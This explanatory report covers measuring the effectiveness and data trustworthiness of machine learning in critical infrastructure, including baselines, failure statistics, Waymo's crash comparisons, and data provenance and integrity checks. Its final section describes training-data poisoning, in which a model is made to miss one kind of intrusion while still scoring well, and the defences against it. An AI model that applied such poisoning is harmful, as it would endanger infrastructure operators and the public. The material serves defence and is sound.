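# Measuring the Effectiveness and Data Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems in Critical Infrastructure

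## What machine learning does in critical infrastructure and what has to be measured

Critical infrastructure is the machinery, facilities and information systems that a society cannot do without, such as power grids, waterworks, pipelines, railways, hospitals and nuclear plants. Many of the organisations that run them now use machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software builds a statistical model from past data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The models forecast supply and demand, detect faults and intrusions, and advise control-room staff. Anyone who buys, runs or regulates such a system needs to know whether it does its job and whether its data can be trusted. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that adoption in the United States is outpacing safeguards, which makes this need greater.

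The most commonly cited legal definition of critical infrastructure, a US one from 2001, covers systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. US policy groups them into 16 sectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that when officials tried to list the assets one by one, the federal database reached 77,069 entries by 2006, including petting zoos. Policy has since moved part of the way from assets towards functions, such as keeping the electricity on when a substation fails. Functions are also the better guide for measurement, because they direct testing to the service the public receives. For example, even a model that predicts pump failures perfectly achieves little if it doesn't reduce the number of households that lose their water.

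The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does not count AI itself as critical infrastructure. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, describes AI as something that infrastructure supports, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. Since autumn 2026, US agencies have often written "super intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI", so a search for official guidance should include both terms.

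### From the sensor to the decision

The computers that matter most here are operational technology (OT), which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. OT opens breakers, runs pumps and sets railway signals, and every critical infrastructure contains some.

Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to sort OT and the office networks around it into levels numbered 0 to 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA published with eight partner agencies, uses the model to show where AI is used. A single pressure reading from a water main can illustrate the levels.

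The reading begins at Level 0, the field devices, where a sensor on the pipe turns pressure into an electrical signal. At Level 1, a local controller, typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), converts the signal into a number and may act on it immediately, for instance by slowing a pump. At Level 2, which supervises a whole process, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from many controllers and shows them to an operator on a screen, the human-machine interface. At Level 3, which covers the site, a database called a historian stores the readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where planners and analysts work with copies of the data.

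A machine-learning model can operate at several points in this chain. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models at Level 1. A model that looks for early signs of equipment trouble usually reads from the SCADA system or the historian. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, typically sit at Levels 4 and 5 and work on exported data. A model's output may appear on a screen, where an operator decides whether to send a crew or close a valve, or it may go directly to a controller, which moves an actuator such as a valve motor. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because trouble can escalate before anyone notices it.

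A pressure reading passes through several devices before it reaches a model at Level 3, and any of them can alter it. A controller may repeat the last good value when a sensor drops out. A historian may discard readings that barely differ from the one before. The model learns from the values the historian kept, which are usually close to the actual pressure in the pipe but can be far from it when accuracy matters most.

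### Three recurring jobs

Forecasting is the most established use. Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) has to balance electricity supply and demand, and on 8 July 2025 solar panels briefly supplied 40 per cent of the country's electricity, peaking at 14,023 megawatts (MW). NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* describes Quartz Solar, a tool that NESO developed with the non-profit Open Climate Fix and now uses in its control room. The tool combines satellite images with weather data to forecast up to 36 hours ahead, and it updates the forecast every minute. Staff use the forecast to decide how much reserve to hold, which is spare capacity kept ready in case generation falls short. NESO estimates that this saves about £30 million a year.

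Detection means noticing that something has gone wrong, such as a failing bearing, a leak or an intruder on the network. Thames Water, which supplies the London region, signed a 13-month contract in 2026 for Origin Orbit, which applies AI to satellite data to show where pipes may be leaking. In an earlier 18-week trial, the method helped find more than 800 leaks and saved an estimated 8.7 million litres a day. The company expects the contract to save 100 million litres a day. At the trial's average of roughly 11,000 litres per leak, that would require finding about 9,000 leaks, or about 160 a week. The announcement does not include the number of places where crews searched and found nothing.

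The third job is to advise operators or, more rarely, to control equipment directly. DB InfraGO runs most of Germany's rail network, where one late train quickly delays others. Its software could already detect two trains heading for the same stretch of track, but dispatchers relied on experience to decide which should wait. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes an assistant, then in a pilot, that helps them decide. Slides by Richta show an optimiser at the core, with hand-written rules to prepare its inputs and a learned model to choose trains' speed profiles, which improved performance by up to about 10 per cent. The team also tried using machine learning to decide whether two trains should swap order, but it brought no significant gain and they left it out.

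Electricity operators are at a similar stage. The Dutch-German grid company TenneT has a tool called GridOptions in its control room. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* places it among the first AI tools that offer context and recommendations but leave the decision to a human. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan report in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that California's grid operator is piloting a language-model tool to help coordinate planned maintenance outages.

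Each job can fail in a different way, so no single score suits all of them. The error in a power forecast can be measured in megawatts. A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real event. Advice is harder to score because an operator may ignore a good recommendation or follow a bad one.

### Four questions that people run together

Saying that a machine-learning system "works" can mean that the model is accurate, that using it improves the service, that its data are reliable, or that the whole system is safe. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another, and Quartz Solar is an example of how much the claims can differ.

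Accuracy is the narrowest of the things to be measured. Developers fit a model to training data, which are records of past conditions and usually of what followed. They then run it on test data, records that they held back, and compare its output with the ground truth, the best available record of what really happened. They hold data back because a model can match its training data closely and still fail on anything new. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes this fault, known as overfitting. For the solar project, NESO reports that its 2021 model had a mean absolute error of 650 MW, meaning that the forecast missed by 650 MW on average, whether high or low. The best model from the project's research phase missed by 233 MW, a cut of 64 per cent.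 *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (pv magazine, 2025) reports errors falling by half. The two figures need not conflict, because the size of an error depends on how far ahead the forecast is made, and the size of an improvement depends on the older method used for comparison. A percentage improvement is hard to interpret without knowing both.

Whether the forecast improves the service depends on how people use it. If control-room staff had kept buying as much reserve as before, the error would still have fallen by 64 per cent, but nothing would have been saved. The claimed £30 million saving therefore needs separate evidence. NESO gives the figure without the calculation behind it or the spending it assumes would otherwise have occurred, and pv magazine attributes the same figure to Open Climate Fix, which built the tool. A saving is plausible because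 a smaller error justifies a smaller reserve, but the only evidence for its size is the word of the two organisations that developed the tool.

Neither figure shows whether the data the tool is receiving now are sound. A satellite image can arrive late, and a weather feed can stop updating while its last values still look normal. A good score on archived records, which have usually been cleaned, does not rule out such faults in live data.

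Safety is the broadest thing to measure because it depends on the model, the software around it, the operators, and the fallback, which is the conventional control or manual procedure that takes over when the model fails. CISA uses the word to mean physical safety in an OT environment, where equipment can harm people or property. Even an accurate model can reduce safety if operators rely on it so much that they lose the skill to run the plant by hand, a risk that CISA lists. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) point out in *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* that poor data need not cause harm if the system detects the problem and moves to a safe state, and that reliable data cannot make an unsafe model safe.

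### Effectiveness and data trustworthiness

Effectiveness is how far a deployed system achieves its stated purpose under real operating conditions, compared with what the operator would do without it. Most published claims lack this comparison. Thames Water found 88 per cent more leaks in July 2026 than in July 2025, according to Water Industry Journal's *Using satellites, AI and acoustic sensors to hunt down leaks*. Over the same period, the company increased its stock of acoustic sensors, which detect the sound of escaping water, from 21,000 to more than 75,000. A drought probably also caused more leaks, because dry ground shrinks and shifts, which strains the pipes. It is therefore impossible to tell from the count alone how much the detection software contributed.

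Data quality refers to measurable properties of data, such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness. Data trustworthiness is the degree to which verifiable evidence justifies relying on given data for a given task at a given time, a definition that comes from the systematic review by Gopinath and colleagues. Readings can be accurate even when no one can prove it, and a complete record of where a reading came from and who handled it does not prove that the sensor was right. Adel and colleagues divide the checking of data into two questions, "is it the right data?" and "is the data right?". For example, accurate pressure readings from the wrong district would pass only the second check.

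A machine-learning system can have trustworthy data without being effective, or the reverse. For example, a waterworks might use a model to predict pump failures from vibration readings. The sensors have current calibration certificates, the logs are complete, and the readings match those of an independent instrument, so the data are trustworthy. But the model is not effective, because it gives no earlier warning than the mechanic who walks round once a week and listens. At a second waterworks, the model beats the mechanic by three days, month after month, but it learned from logs that a former contractor left behind, and nobody knows which sensors produced them or whether someone edited them. This model has been effective so far, but its owner has no good grounds for relying on the data and cannot tell which change to the plant will make the model stop working well.

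### Why the evidence is hard to get

The events that matter most are rare. PUB, Singapore's water agency, repaired 267 leaks in 2024 across 6,000 kilometres of pipe, according to its *Keeping Singapore's potable water pipe network in good order*. On any given day, a given kilometre of pipe therefore had about a one in 8,000 chance of a leak that needed repair, and a program that never raised an alarm would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. PUB also uses a leak finder that it built with Bentley Systems. Its reported accuracy on historical data is more than 80 per cent, but it found only two leaks in its first three months of use, too few to confirm or refute that figure. Regional blackouts and dam failures are even rarer than leaks, and an operator may have no local examples of them.

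Ground truth often comes late, and sometimes never. Thames Water's head of leakage notes that customers never see a huge proportion of the company's leaks, because they are underground. If the detector misses a leak and nobody else notices it, the leak is never recorded, so the company can count only the leaks it finds. In maintenance, once a crew replaces a part because of a warning, nobody will learn whether it would have failed. Solar output is also partly inferred. Under NESO's project plan, the system estimates what Britain's panels are generating "now", as well as what they will generate later.

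Operators also cannot experiment freely on a live system, for example by bursting a water main to test an alarm. CISA advises them to begin on infrastructure built for testing, then move to realistic non-production systems that may include real control hardware, and to test in the live plant only after sufficient testing elsewhere. This advice is sound, but it means that much of the evidence available before deployment comes from systems other than the plant itself.

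Finally, some errors are deliberate. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory that seven US government bodies last updated in July, warns of attackers who manipulated the data on operators' screens and SCADA displays in several sectors, disrupting operations and causing financial loss. Unlike a worn sensor, an attacker can choose false values that look normal. If those values also reach the historian, they can enter the next model's training data. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a monitor that compares new readings with a corrupted reference may miss the original problem.

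## Stating what the system must achieve, and compared with what

Evidence this scarce is easy to misread, so an operator should decide what will count as success before the system starts running. A purpose such as "fewer generator breakdowns" is too loose to test until the operator states the system's function, the operating conditions in which the claim holds, the outcome to measure, the baseline, the period, the threshold for success, and the action to take if the system misses it. People often leave out the action, and a failed test may then lead to no change.

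Writing all this down in advance also stops anyone from choosing the measure after seeing the results. Suppose a company tracks ten unrelated indicators, and each has a one in 20 chance of showing a convincing improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent.

### A worked example: warning of generator failures

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners includes a fictional business case. A company loses time and money when its industrial generators fail, and it considers a machine-learning system to detect potential failures 30 days in advance. The company will consider the system a success if downtime falls by 25 per cent, maintenance costs fall by 15 per cent and overall equipment effectiveness improves by 10 per cent. It also wants erroneous alarms to be "rare", and it recognises that bad predictions could lead it to replace equipment too early.

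This goal is more precise than most published ones, but people could still reasonably disagree about whether the system had met it. The table shows one way to fill in the missing details, using invented values for a fleet of 50 generators.

| Part of the claim | In CISA's example | A completed version |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Detect potential failures 30 days ahead | Warn planners 30 to 90 days before a failure that would force a shutdown |
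| Operating conditions | Missing | One generator model, normal load, all vibration and temperature sensors reporting |
| Outcome | Downtime, maintenance cost, equipment effectiveness | Hours of unplanned downtime per generator; maintenance cost, including inspections after false alarms |
| Baseline | Missing | The same model at sites that keep the present inspection schedule |
| Period | Missing | Three years, with a review after one |
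| Threshold | 25% less downtime, 15% lower cost, "rare" erroneous alarms | The same two cuts, and at most 12 false alarms a year across the fleet |
| Action if missed | Missing | Return to scheduled inspections and end the contract |

The missing baseline matters most, because the company could compare downtime with last year's, with a five-year average or with similar generators elsewhere, and each comparison would set a different target. CISA advises operators to consider whether an established capability would meet the need before they turn to AI, and the test should also compare the model with that capability. If a simple alarm on bearing temperature would cut downtime by 20 per cent and the learned model cuts it by 25 per cent, the model adds only five percentage points.

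Downtime can also fall for unrelated reasons. The company might retire its oldest generators or hire more mechanics in the same year, and a project that installs new sensors usually makes staff pay closer attention to the machines. Costs are even easier to misread because they fall whenever crews do less maintenance, and the resulting failures may occur after measurement ends.

"Rare" also needs a number. A rate of one false alarm per thousand generator-days, which sounds rare, would send crews out unnecessarily about 18 times a year in a fleet of 50. A 10 per cent improvement in equipment effectiveness could mean a rise from 80 per cent to either 88 or 90. That measure is normally the product of availability, speed and quality, so it partly counts the downtime a second time.

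### Why one good year proves little

Suppose the fleet normally has 10 failures a year, and in the first year with the new system it has seven. That is a 30 per cent drop, which looks better than the target. But the number of failures varies from year to year even when nothing has changed. If failures are independent of each other and their average rate λ is constant, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k failures in a year:

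P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

With λ = 10, the probabilities of zero to seven failures add up to 0.22, so a company that had bought nothing would have seven or fewer failures in about 22 per cent of years.

A stricter threshold creates the opposite problem. Four or fewer failures would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so such a year would be fairly convincing. But a system that really cut the average by a quarter, to 7.5 failures a year, would have only a 13 per cent chance of producing such a year, so the company would reject it about seven times out of eight. To keep both mistakes reasonably unlikely, the company would need a period in which it would normally expect about 90 failures, which is nine years for this fleet or one year of pooled results from nine fleets like it.

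Real failures make the problem worse because they cluster, as when a heatwave or a faulty batch of parts affects many machines at once, and because one long outage can account for most of a year's downtime. The company can keep downtime as its long-term outcome and judge the first year by a measure based on more frequent events, such as the share of alarms after which an inspection finds a developing fault. That share is only a stand-in for downtime, so the company has to show that the two are connected.

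### The evaluation contract

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect a measurement to a claim. They are concerned with data that companies collect for monitoring or for regulators and that other people later use to compare systems. They recommend starting from the claim and working out what evidence it needs, because evaluators too often start from the data they already have.

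The contract guards against several kinds of mismatch. A construct mismatch occurs when the measured quantity is not what the claim is about. For example, a water company that wants to save water might count the leaks it finds, but one burst main can lose more water than many dripping joints. An exposure mismatch occurs when a count lacks a suitable denominator, such as when someone compares two companies' leak totals without adjusting for the length of their pipes.

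In a domain mismatch, the evidence comes from conditions that differ from those the claim covers, such as iron pipes in summer when the claim includes plastic pipes in winter. A capture mismatch is a difference in how events are detected and recorded, as when Thames Water added acoustic sensors between its 2025 and 2026 leak counts.

Lin and colleagues also require the contract to cover governance by stating who holds the data, who chose the comparison and whether an outsider can check the result. The organisation with the fullest records usually has a stake in the answer. They would keep the operator involved, because a rigorous evaluation is often impossible without it, but they ask for open methods and independent replication. They also warn that an operator may never recover information that it did not log from the start. For the generators, that information would include the hours each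 machine ran with the warning system working.

Lin and colleagues have not yet turned the contract into a working protocol, and they say its use outside driving needs more study. It is mainly useful to a utility as a checklist to go with the written claim. The claim already covers the outcome and the conditions, but a utility can easily write one without asking how events get into the records.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

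Few infrastructure operators publish enough for an outsider to go through that checklist. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, is an exception. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. Over that distance, its cars were in about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 1,020 at the benchmark rate.

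Dividing by miles driven adjusts for exposure, but the two rates are comparable only if they count the same thing. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it has to compare them with crashed human-driven vehicles. US police records contain about 1.8 vehicles per crash, so using the number of human crashes would make Waymo's taxis look almost 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as the correct comparison does.

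Waymo matches its human benchmark to the domain by using crashes by human drivers in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways, and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It does not adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

The completeness of crash reporting is harder to match. Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury to the federal road-safety regulator, but police never hear of about 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes. Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be smaller, at about 74 per cent.

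*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) addressed the same problem by removing minor incidents from the driverless figures and leaving the human figures unchanged. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

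The two estimates for injury crashes, 81 and 82 per cent, are almost identical but rest on different baselines. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets where its taxis work. The estimated reduction in San Francisco is 76 per cent with the first baseline and 90 per cent with the second. Both support the claim that the taxis crash less often, but the exact percentage depends on which human drivers they are compared with.

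The result is also harder to interpret because about half of the Waymo cars in the reportable driverless crashes were empty, which left fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found in federal reports from all operators of driverless cars that 28 per cent of their more serious crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44 per cent, which removed about 42 per cent of the gap. But empty cars are unlikely to explain most of Waymo's advantage, because crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82 per cent, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

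Jang also shows how company practice can distort a measure of severity. In the federal reports, only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. The driverless car is usually the one hit while standing still, so damage alone would not produce this pattern. Fleet operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even after a minor collision. A utility that counts repair orders as failures could be misled in the same way if its new system opens repair orders automatically.

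The average human driver is also only one possible baseline. That average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it and still be less safe than a careful person. To compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, Waymo would need to know how many miles such people drive, and nobody records this. A utility can similarly compare a system with inspections as crews actually carry them out or as the manual prescribes them. Comparing it with actual inspections measures the improvement over current practice, while comparing it with the prescribed ones helps managers decide whether enforcing the manual would have been cheaper.

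In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that current data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Although this check was independent, it relied on mileage that Waymo chose to publish, and other companies do not release comparable figures.

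Waymo's freeway incidents in November 2026 showed how much the stated operating conditions matter. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a section of Route 101 closed for roadworks, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere but continued driverless rides on surface streets. It had already paused freeway rides in May over similar problems, and later reported more than a dozen entries into closed work zones.

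The 82 per cent figure covers only surface streets, so none of this contradicts it, but nor is it evidence that the cars were ready for freeways. There was also a construct mismatch, because a crash rate excludes incidents like the one on Route 101, where Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing collided. Likewise, a water company that has tested a leak detector on iron mains in a city would need a new claim and a new test before relying on it for plastic mains in the countryside.

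### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Waymo can compare its cars with other vehicles on the same streets. Most utilities have no ready-made comparison, so they have to estimate what would have happened without the system (the counterfactual). This is easiest for forecasts. A solar forecast does not affect the weather, so an operator can run the old and new methods side by side and score both against the same weather. A maintenance warning or advice is harder to assess, because people act on it and change the outcome.

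A before-and-after comparison is the cheapest approach, and sometimes the only one available, but it mixes the system's effect with the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. It is especially misleading when a company buys a system in response to a bad year. Suppose the generator fleet has just had 14 failures, though its long-run average is still 10 a year. Even if the company does nothing, there is a 58 per cent chance that the next year brings 10 or fewer, a drop of more than a quarter. Using several years of earlier records and adjusting for weather and workload reduces the risk of being misled, but cannot remove the effect of new staff or equipment that arrived with the software.

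A company gets better evidence by installing the system at some sites and comparing them with similar sites that carry on as before. A water company could match districts by the age and material of their pipes, water pressure and past leakage, then compare how much leakage changes in each group. If leakage falls from 100 to 80 units in the districts with the system and from 100 to 90 in the others, the best estimate of the effect is 10 units, not 20. This method suits companies with many similar assets, such as pumping stations, substations or rail depots. It works badly if managers give the system to their keenest teams, or if they move repair crews from the comparison districts to follow up the new alarms.

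Few companies can install a system everywhere at once. In a staggered introduction, each site moves from the old method to the new one on a different date, and the company uses the sites still waiting as a comparison over the same period. If the company draws the order by lot, managers cannot put the easiest sites first. This is often the best choice for leak detection or predictive maintenance, because it costs little more than an ordinary rollout and every site eventually gets the system. The company must not speed up the schedule when early results look good. Software updates during the rollout can mean that the last sites receive a different product from the first, so the company should keep the version fixed or record each update.

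With randomised switching, the company decides at random whether the system is on or off at one site for each period, such as a day or a week. The site is compared with itself, and operators cannot save the system for easy days. The method suits decisions with quick, reversible effects, such as scheduling pumps to save electricity or advising dispatchers on minor train delays. Each period must be long enough for the effects of the previous one to fade. If the system fills a reservoir cheaply on Monday, the old method will benefit on Tuesday, so the company should exclude the first hours after each switch or use longer periods. Switching is a poor test of maintenance warnings, whose effects last for months, and it is unacceptable where withholding an alarm could put people in danger.

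A national control room has no matched site and cannot introduce a tool district by district. NESO could hide its new solar forecast from staff on random days, but they would have worse information and customers would pay for the extra reserve. A safer option is to apply the same reserve-buying rule to archived forecasts from both methods. The difference in cost would give an estimate of the saving that outsiders could check against the £30 million, although its accuracy would depend on how closely staff follow the rule in practice.

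## Checking the records used for training and testing

All these comparisons, like the model's training, rely on stored records. If the records are wrong, the model can learn the error, and a test against the same records can then score that error as correct. An operator should therefore check the records before anyone uses them to train or test a model.

The table lists six checks in the order in which to make them, because later checks often depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody can look up a sensor's calibration without knowing which sensor produced the reading.

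| Check | What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Share of readings that staff can trace to a known sensor, machine and clock | Readings older than the sensor that supposedly made them |
| Processing | Share of values that are missing, filled in or averaged | Long runs of identical values |
| Sensor condition | Share of readings within a valid calibration period; error found at each calibration | A jump in level on the day a technician replaced the sensor |
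| Labels | Disagreement between two engineers who label the same events | Failure dates that match the paperwork and not the breakdown |
| Coverage | Hours and failures recorded in each operating state | A state within the claim that has no recorded failures |
| Alteration | Share of files that match their stored fingerprint; number of unsigned changes | A mismatch that nobody can explain |

The main international standard for measuring data quality in machine learning is ISO/IEC 5259, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)*, a series from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Part 2 (2024) covers 23 characteristics of data, including accuracy, completeness, traceability, balance and representativeness. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but has no metrics, while Part 4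 gives guidance on process, including how to label training data. European standards bodies adopted Parts 1 and 2 in 2025, and a technical report on visualising data quality followed in 2026.

A measure of data quality is of little use without a limit, which depends on the task. A model that forecasts next month's water demand may tolerate a day of missing readings that would ruin a model for detecting burst pipes. In *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, Werner, Schumeg and colleagues describe a method they developed for US Army weapons to find this limit. They damage good data by a known amount and measure how the model responds. The generator company could delete 5, 10 and 20 per cent of its vibration readings, retrain the model each time, and see when the warnings stop being useful. The deletions should match the way real sensors fail, because one week-long gap can do more harm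 than the same number of scattered missing hours.

### Origin, processing and sensor condition

Suppose the generator company holds five years of hourly readings from its 50 machines and a maintenance log with 50 failures. Provenance is the documented origin of these data and the record of every change made to them. It is often lost when a technician replaces a sensor and the historian keeps storing readings under the old name, so readings from two instruments appear to come from one. If the maintenance log uses British local time and the historian uses universal time, their timestamps differ by an hour every summer. A one-hour error hardly matters for a 30-day warning, but in an intrusion detector's training data it could make the damage appear to come before the attack.

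An overall completeness figure can hide large gaps in the data from before failures. The archive should hold about 2.2 million hourly readings for each type of sensor, but only 36,000 of them come from the 30 days before a failure. If failing machines shake their sensors loose and the company loses 40 per cent of the 36,000, the overall missing share rises by only 0.7 percentage points. The company should therefore report missing readings separately for these 30-day periods.

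The archive should mark every value that software filled in, either by repeating the last reading or by linear interpolation, or the model will learn from these values as if they were sensor readings. A good test of the processing record is whether someone who did not write it can use it to reproduce the training file from the raw readings.

Calibration records show how far each sensor had drifted by the time someone checked it. If a sensor read 1 per cent high at one calibration and 6 per cent high at the next, the readings in between contain an error of unknown size that probably grew. The company can correct those readings, exclude them, or keep them and state the error. It has time to do this for archived readings, but live readings need faster tests.

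### Labels and operating conditions

A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, such as "bearing fault". Suppose two engineers independently study 200 past alarms and decide whether each machine had a developing fault. They agree on 180 of the alarms, or 90 per cent. But each engineer finds 20 faults, and only 10 of them are faults that both engineers found.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement that would occur by luck. If both engineers say "no fault" 90 per cent of the time, they would agree on 82 per cent of alarms by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so:

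κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. These engineers disagree too much for the company to treat either one's labels as ground truth. *PaTAS* (2025), which presents a framework for assessing trust in neural networks, reports that a small number of wrong labels can change which of several models ranks best, so wrong labels can also affect a purchase.

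Two engineers who rely on the same misleading log will agree and both be wrong. For instance, the log may give the date the crew closed the job, several days after the breakdown. A model trained on those dates would learn to treat a generator that has already stopped as one that is about to fail. The company can find such errors by comparing a sample of labels with evidence outside the log, such as the control system's shutdown times or photographs of the worn parts.

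The records have to cover the conditions in the written claim, which for these generators specifies one model of machine at normal load. Suppose 45 of the 50 failures happened at normal load, and 42 of those between April and October. The archive contains only three relevant winter failures, and more summer data will not show how well the machine-learning model works in the cold. The company can narrow the claim to the warmer months or obtain winter records from other owners of the same model of generator.

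ISO/IEC treats balance and representativeness as separate characteristics, and they can conflict. A balanced file has similar numbers of failures and healthy periods, which can help a model learn to recognize a developing failure. A representative file has them in the proportions that occur in service, which is necessary for a fair test. The company can therefore balance the training file but should not balance the test file, and it must not put records of the same failure in both files.

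### Detecting altered files

The most detailed official advice on protecting the archive is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing a single reading produces a different code, so a company that keeps the original code somewhere safe can tell whether the file has changed.

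A digital signature adds proof of who approved the file. The NSA advises organisations to sign the original data and to have anyone who revises the data sign the new version. The database should be append-only, meaning that staff can add entries but not overwrite old ones. Software should verify the database's certificate at the start of each training run. If the check fails, the organisation should stop the training and audit the whole database.

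NSA also asks for access controls and a log of how data move through the system. A utility should also log who opened or changed each file, because a signature cannot show that an employee used a colleague's account. A simple measure of exposure is the number of accounts that can write to the archive. If 40 people can change the training records and only three need to, the company can easily reduce its exposure by removing write access from the other 37.

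A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash. If an attacker falsified readings at the controller, or a contractor edited the log before handing it over, a hash computed afterward will still match the false data. The company should compute hashes as close to the sensor as possible and compare some archived readings with a separate record, such as the operators' handwritten log.

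### When a fault becomes the reference

A systematic review by Gopinath and colleagues shows that researchers have studied these checks very unevenly. The reviewers searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and February 2026 on machine-learning systems that sense or control something physical. From 693 records, they read 32 studies in full and kept the 27 that passed a quality threshold. One author selected and coded the studies alone, so a second reader might have grouped them differently. However, adding back the five rejected studies did not change the main conclusions.

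The review identifies 16 concerns about data. Five are about source quality (where the data came from and how people handled them), and 11 are about content quality (whether the values suit the task). Fourteen studies dealt with inaccurate or noisy values, but only three dealt with label quality.

Gopinath and colleagues sort the methods into eight groups: checking data against requirements, cleaning, scoring, tracing provenance, monitoring during operation, detecting drift, protecting training data, and keeping data fresh. Eleven studies covered monitoring during operation, and three covered protecting training data. None covered the whole data life cycle, from requirements to operation.

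This gap matters because engineers usually set a monitor's limits from the same archive that trained the model. If a pressure sensor read too high throughout the training period, both the model and the monitor will treat high readings as normal, and the first alarm may come when a technician installs a correctly calibrated sensor. Gopinath and colleagues pieced this sequence together from several studies, none of which traced it from beginning to end.

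*Federated Unlearning Framework for Digital Twin–Based Aviation Health Monitoring Under Sensor Drift* (Kabashkin, 2025) simulates a fleet of aircraft that use federated learning. Each aircraft trains a model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them into a shared model. The server never receives the raw readings. In the 21st round of training, the pressure sensors in one aircraft's hydraulic system begin to drift, eventually reading 15 per cent too high.

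By round 40, the shared model had learned to treat slightly raised pressure as normal. Its recall for hydraulic faults, the share of real faults it detected, had fallen from 91.1 to 78.3 per cent across the fleet.

A maintenance report confirmed the miscalibration, and the server had kept each aircraft's contributions, so it could rebuild the shared model without those the faulty aircraft had made since round 21. Recall then rose to 89.6 per cent. Without the report, nobody would have known which contributions to remove, and if the server had not stored them, the fleet would have needed retraining.

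The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Kabashkin reports a 34 per cent rise in missed faults, but the recall figures imply a rise of about 144 per cent. In another of his simulations, six corrupted participants out of 30 reduced overall recall by 15 percentage points, so a 13-point fall from one drifting aircraft is surprisingly large, and a real fleet might respond quite differently.

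### Deliberate poisoning

Poisoning means adding or changing training records so that a model learns something false. An attacker may want to make the model worse in general, or to make it miss one thing, such as a particular kind of intrusion, while it otherwise works normally. The narrower attack is harder to notice because, as *PaTAS* warns, a poisoned model may still score well on standard metrics. Test records from the same archive may contain the same false information.

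The defences that NSA recommends include removing unusual records before training, taking a majority vote among several different models, and adding enough good data to outweigh the bad. Removing unusual records works only if the poisoned ones look unusual, and voting requires most of the models to be unaffected. Adding good data helps only if the poisoned examples are few, and it cannot repair a model after training.

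NSA also suggests that slow changes in a model's inputs or performance probably indicate drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but an attacker can also change the data slowly, and a new sensor can cause a sudden, harmless jump. The company should compare the date of the change with its maintenance and access logs before deciding on a cause.

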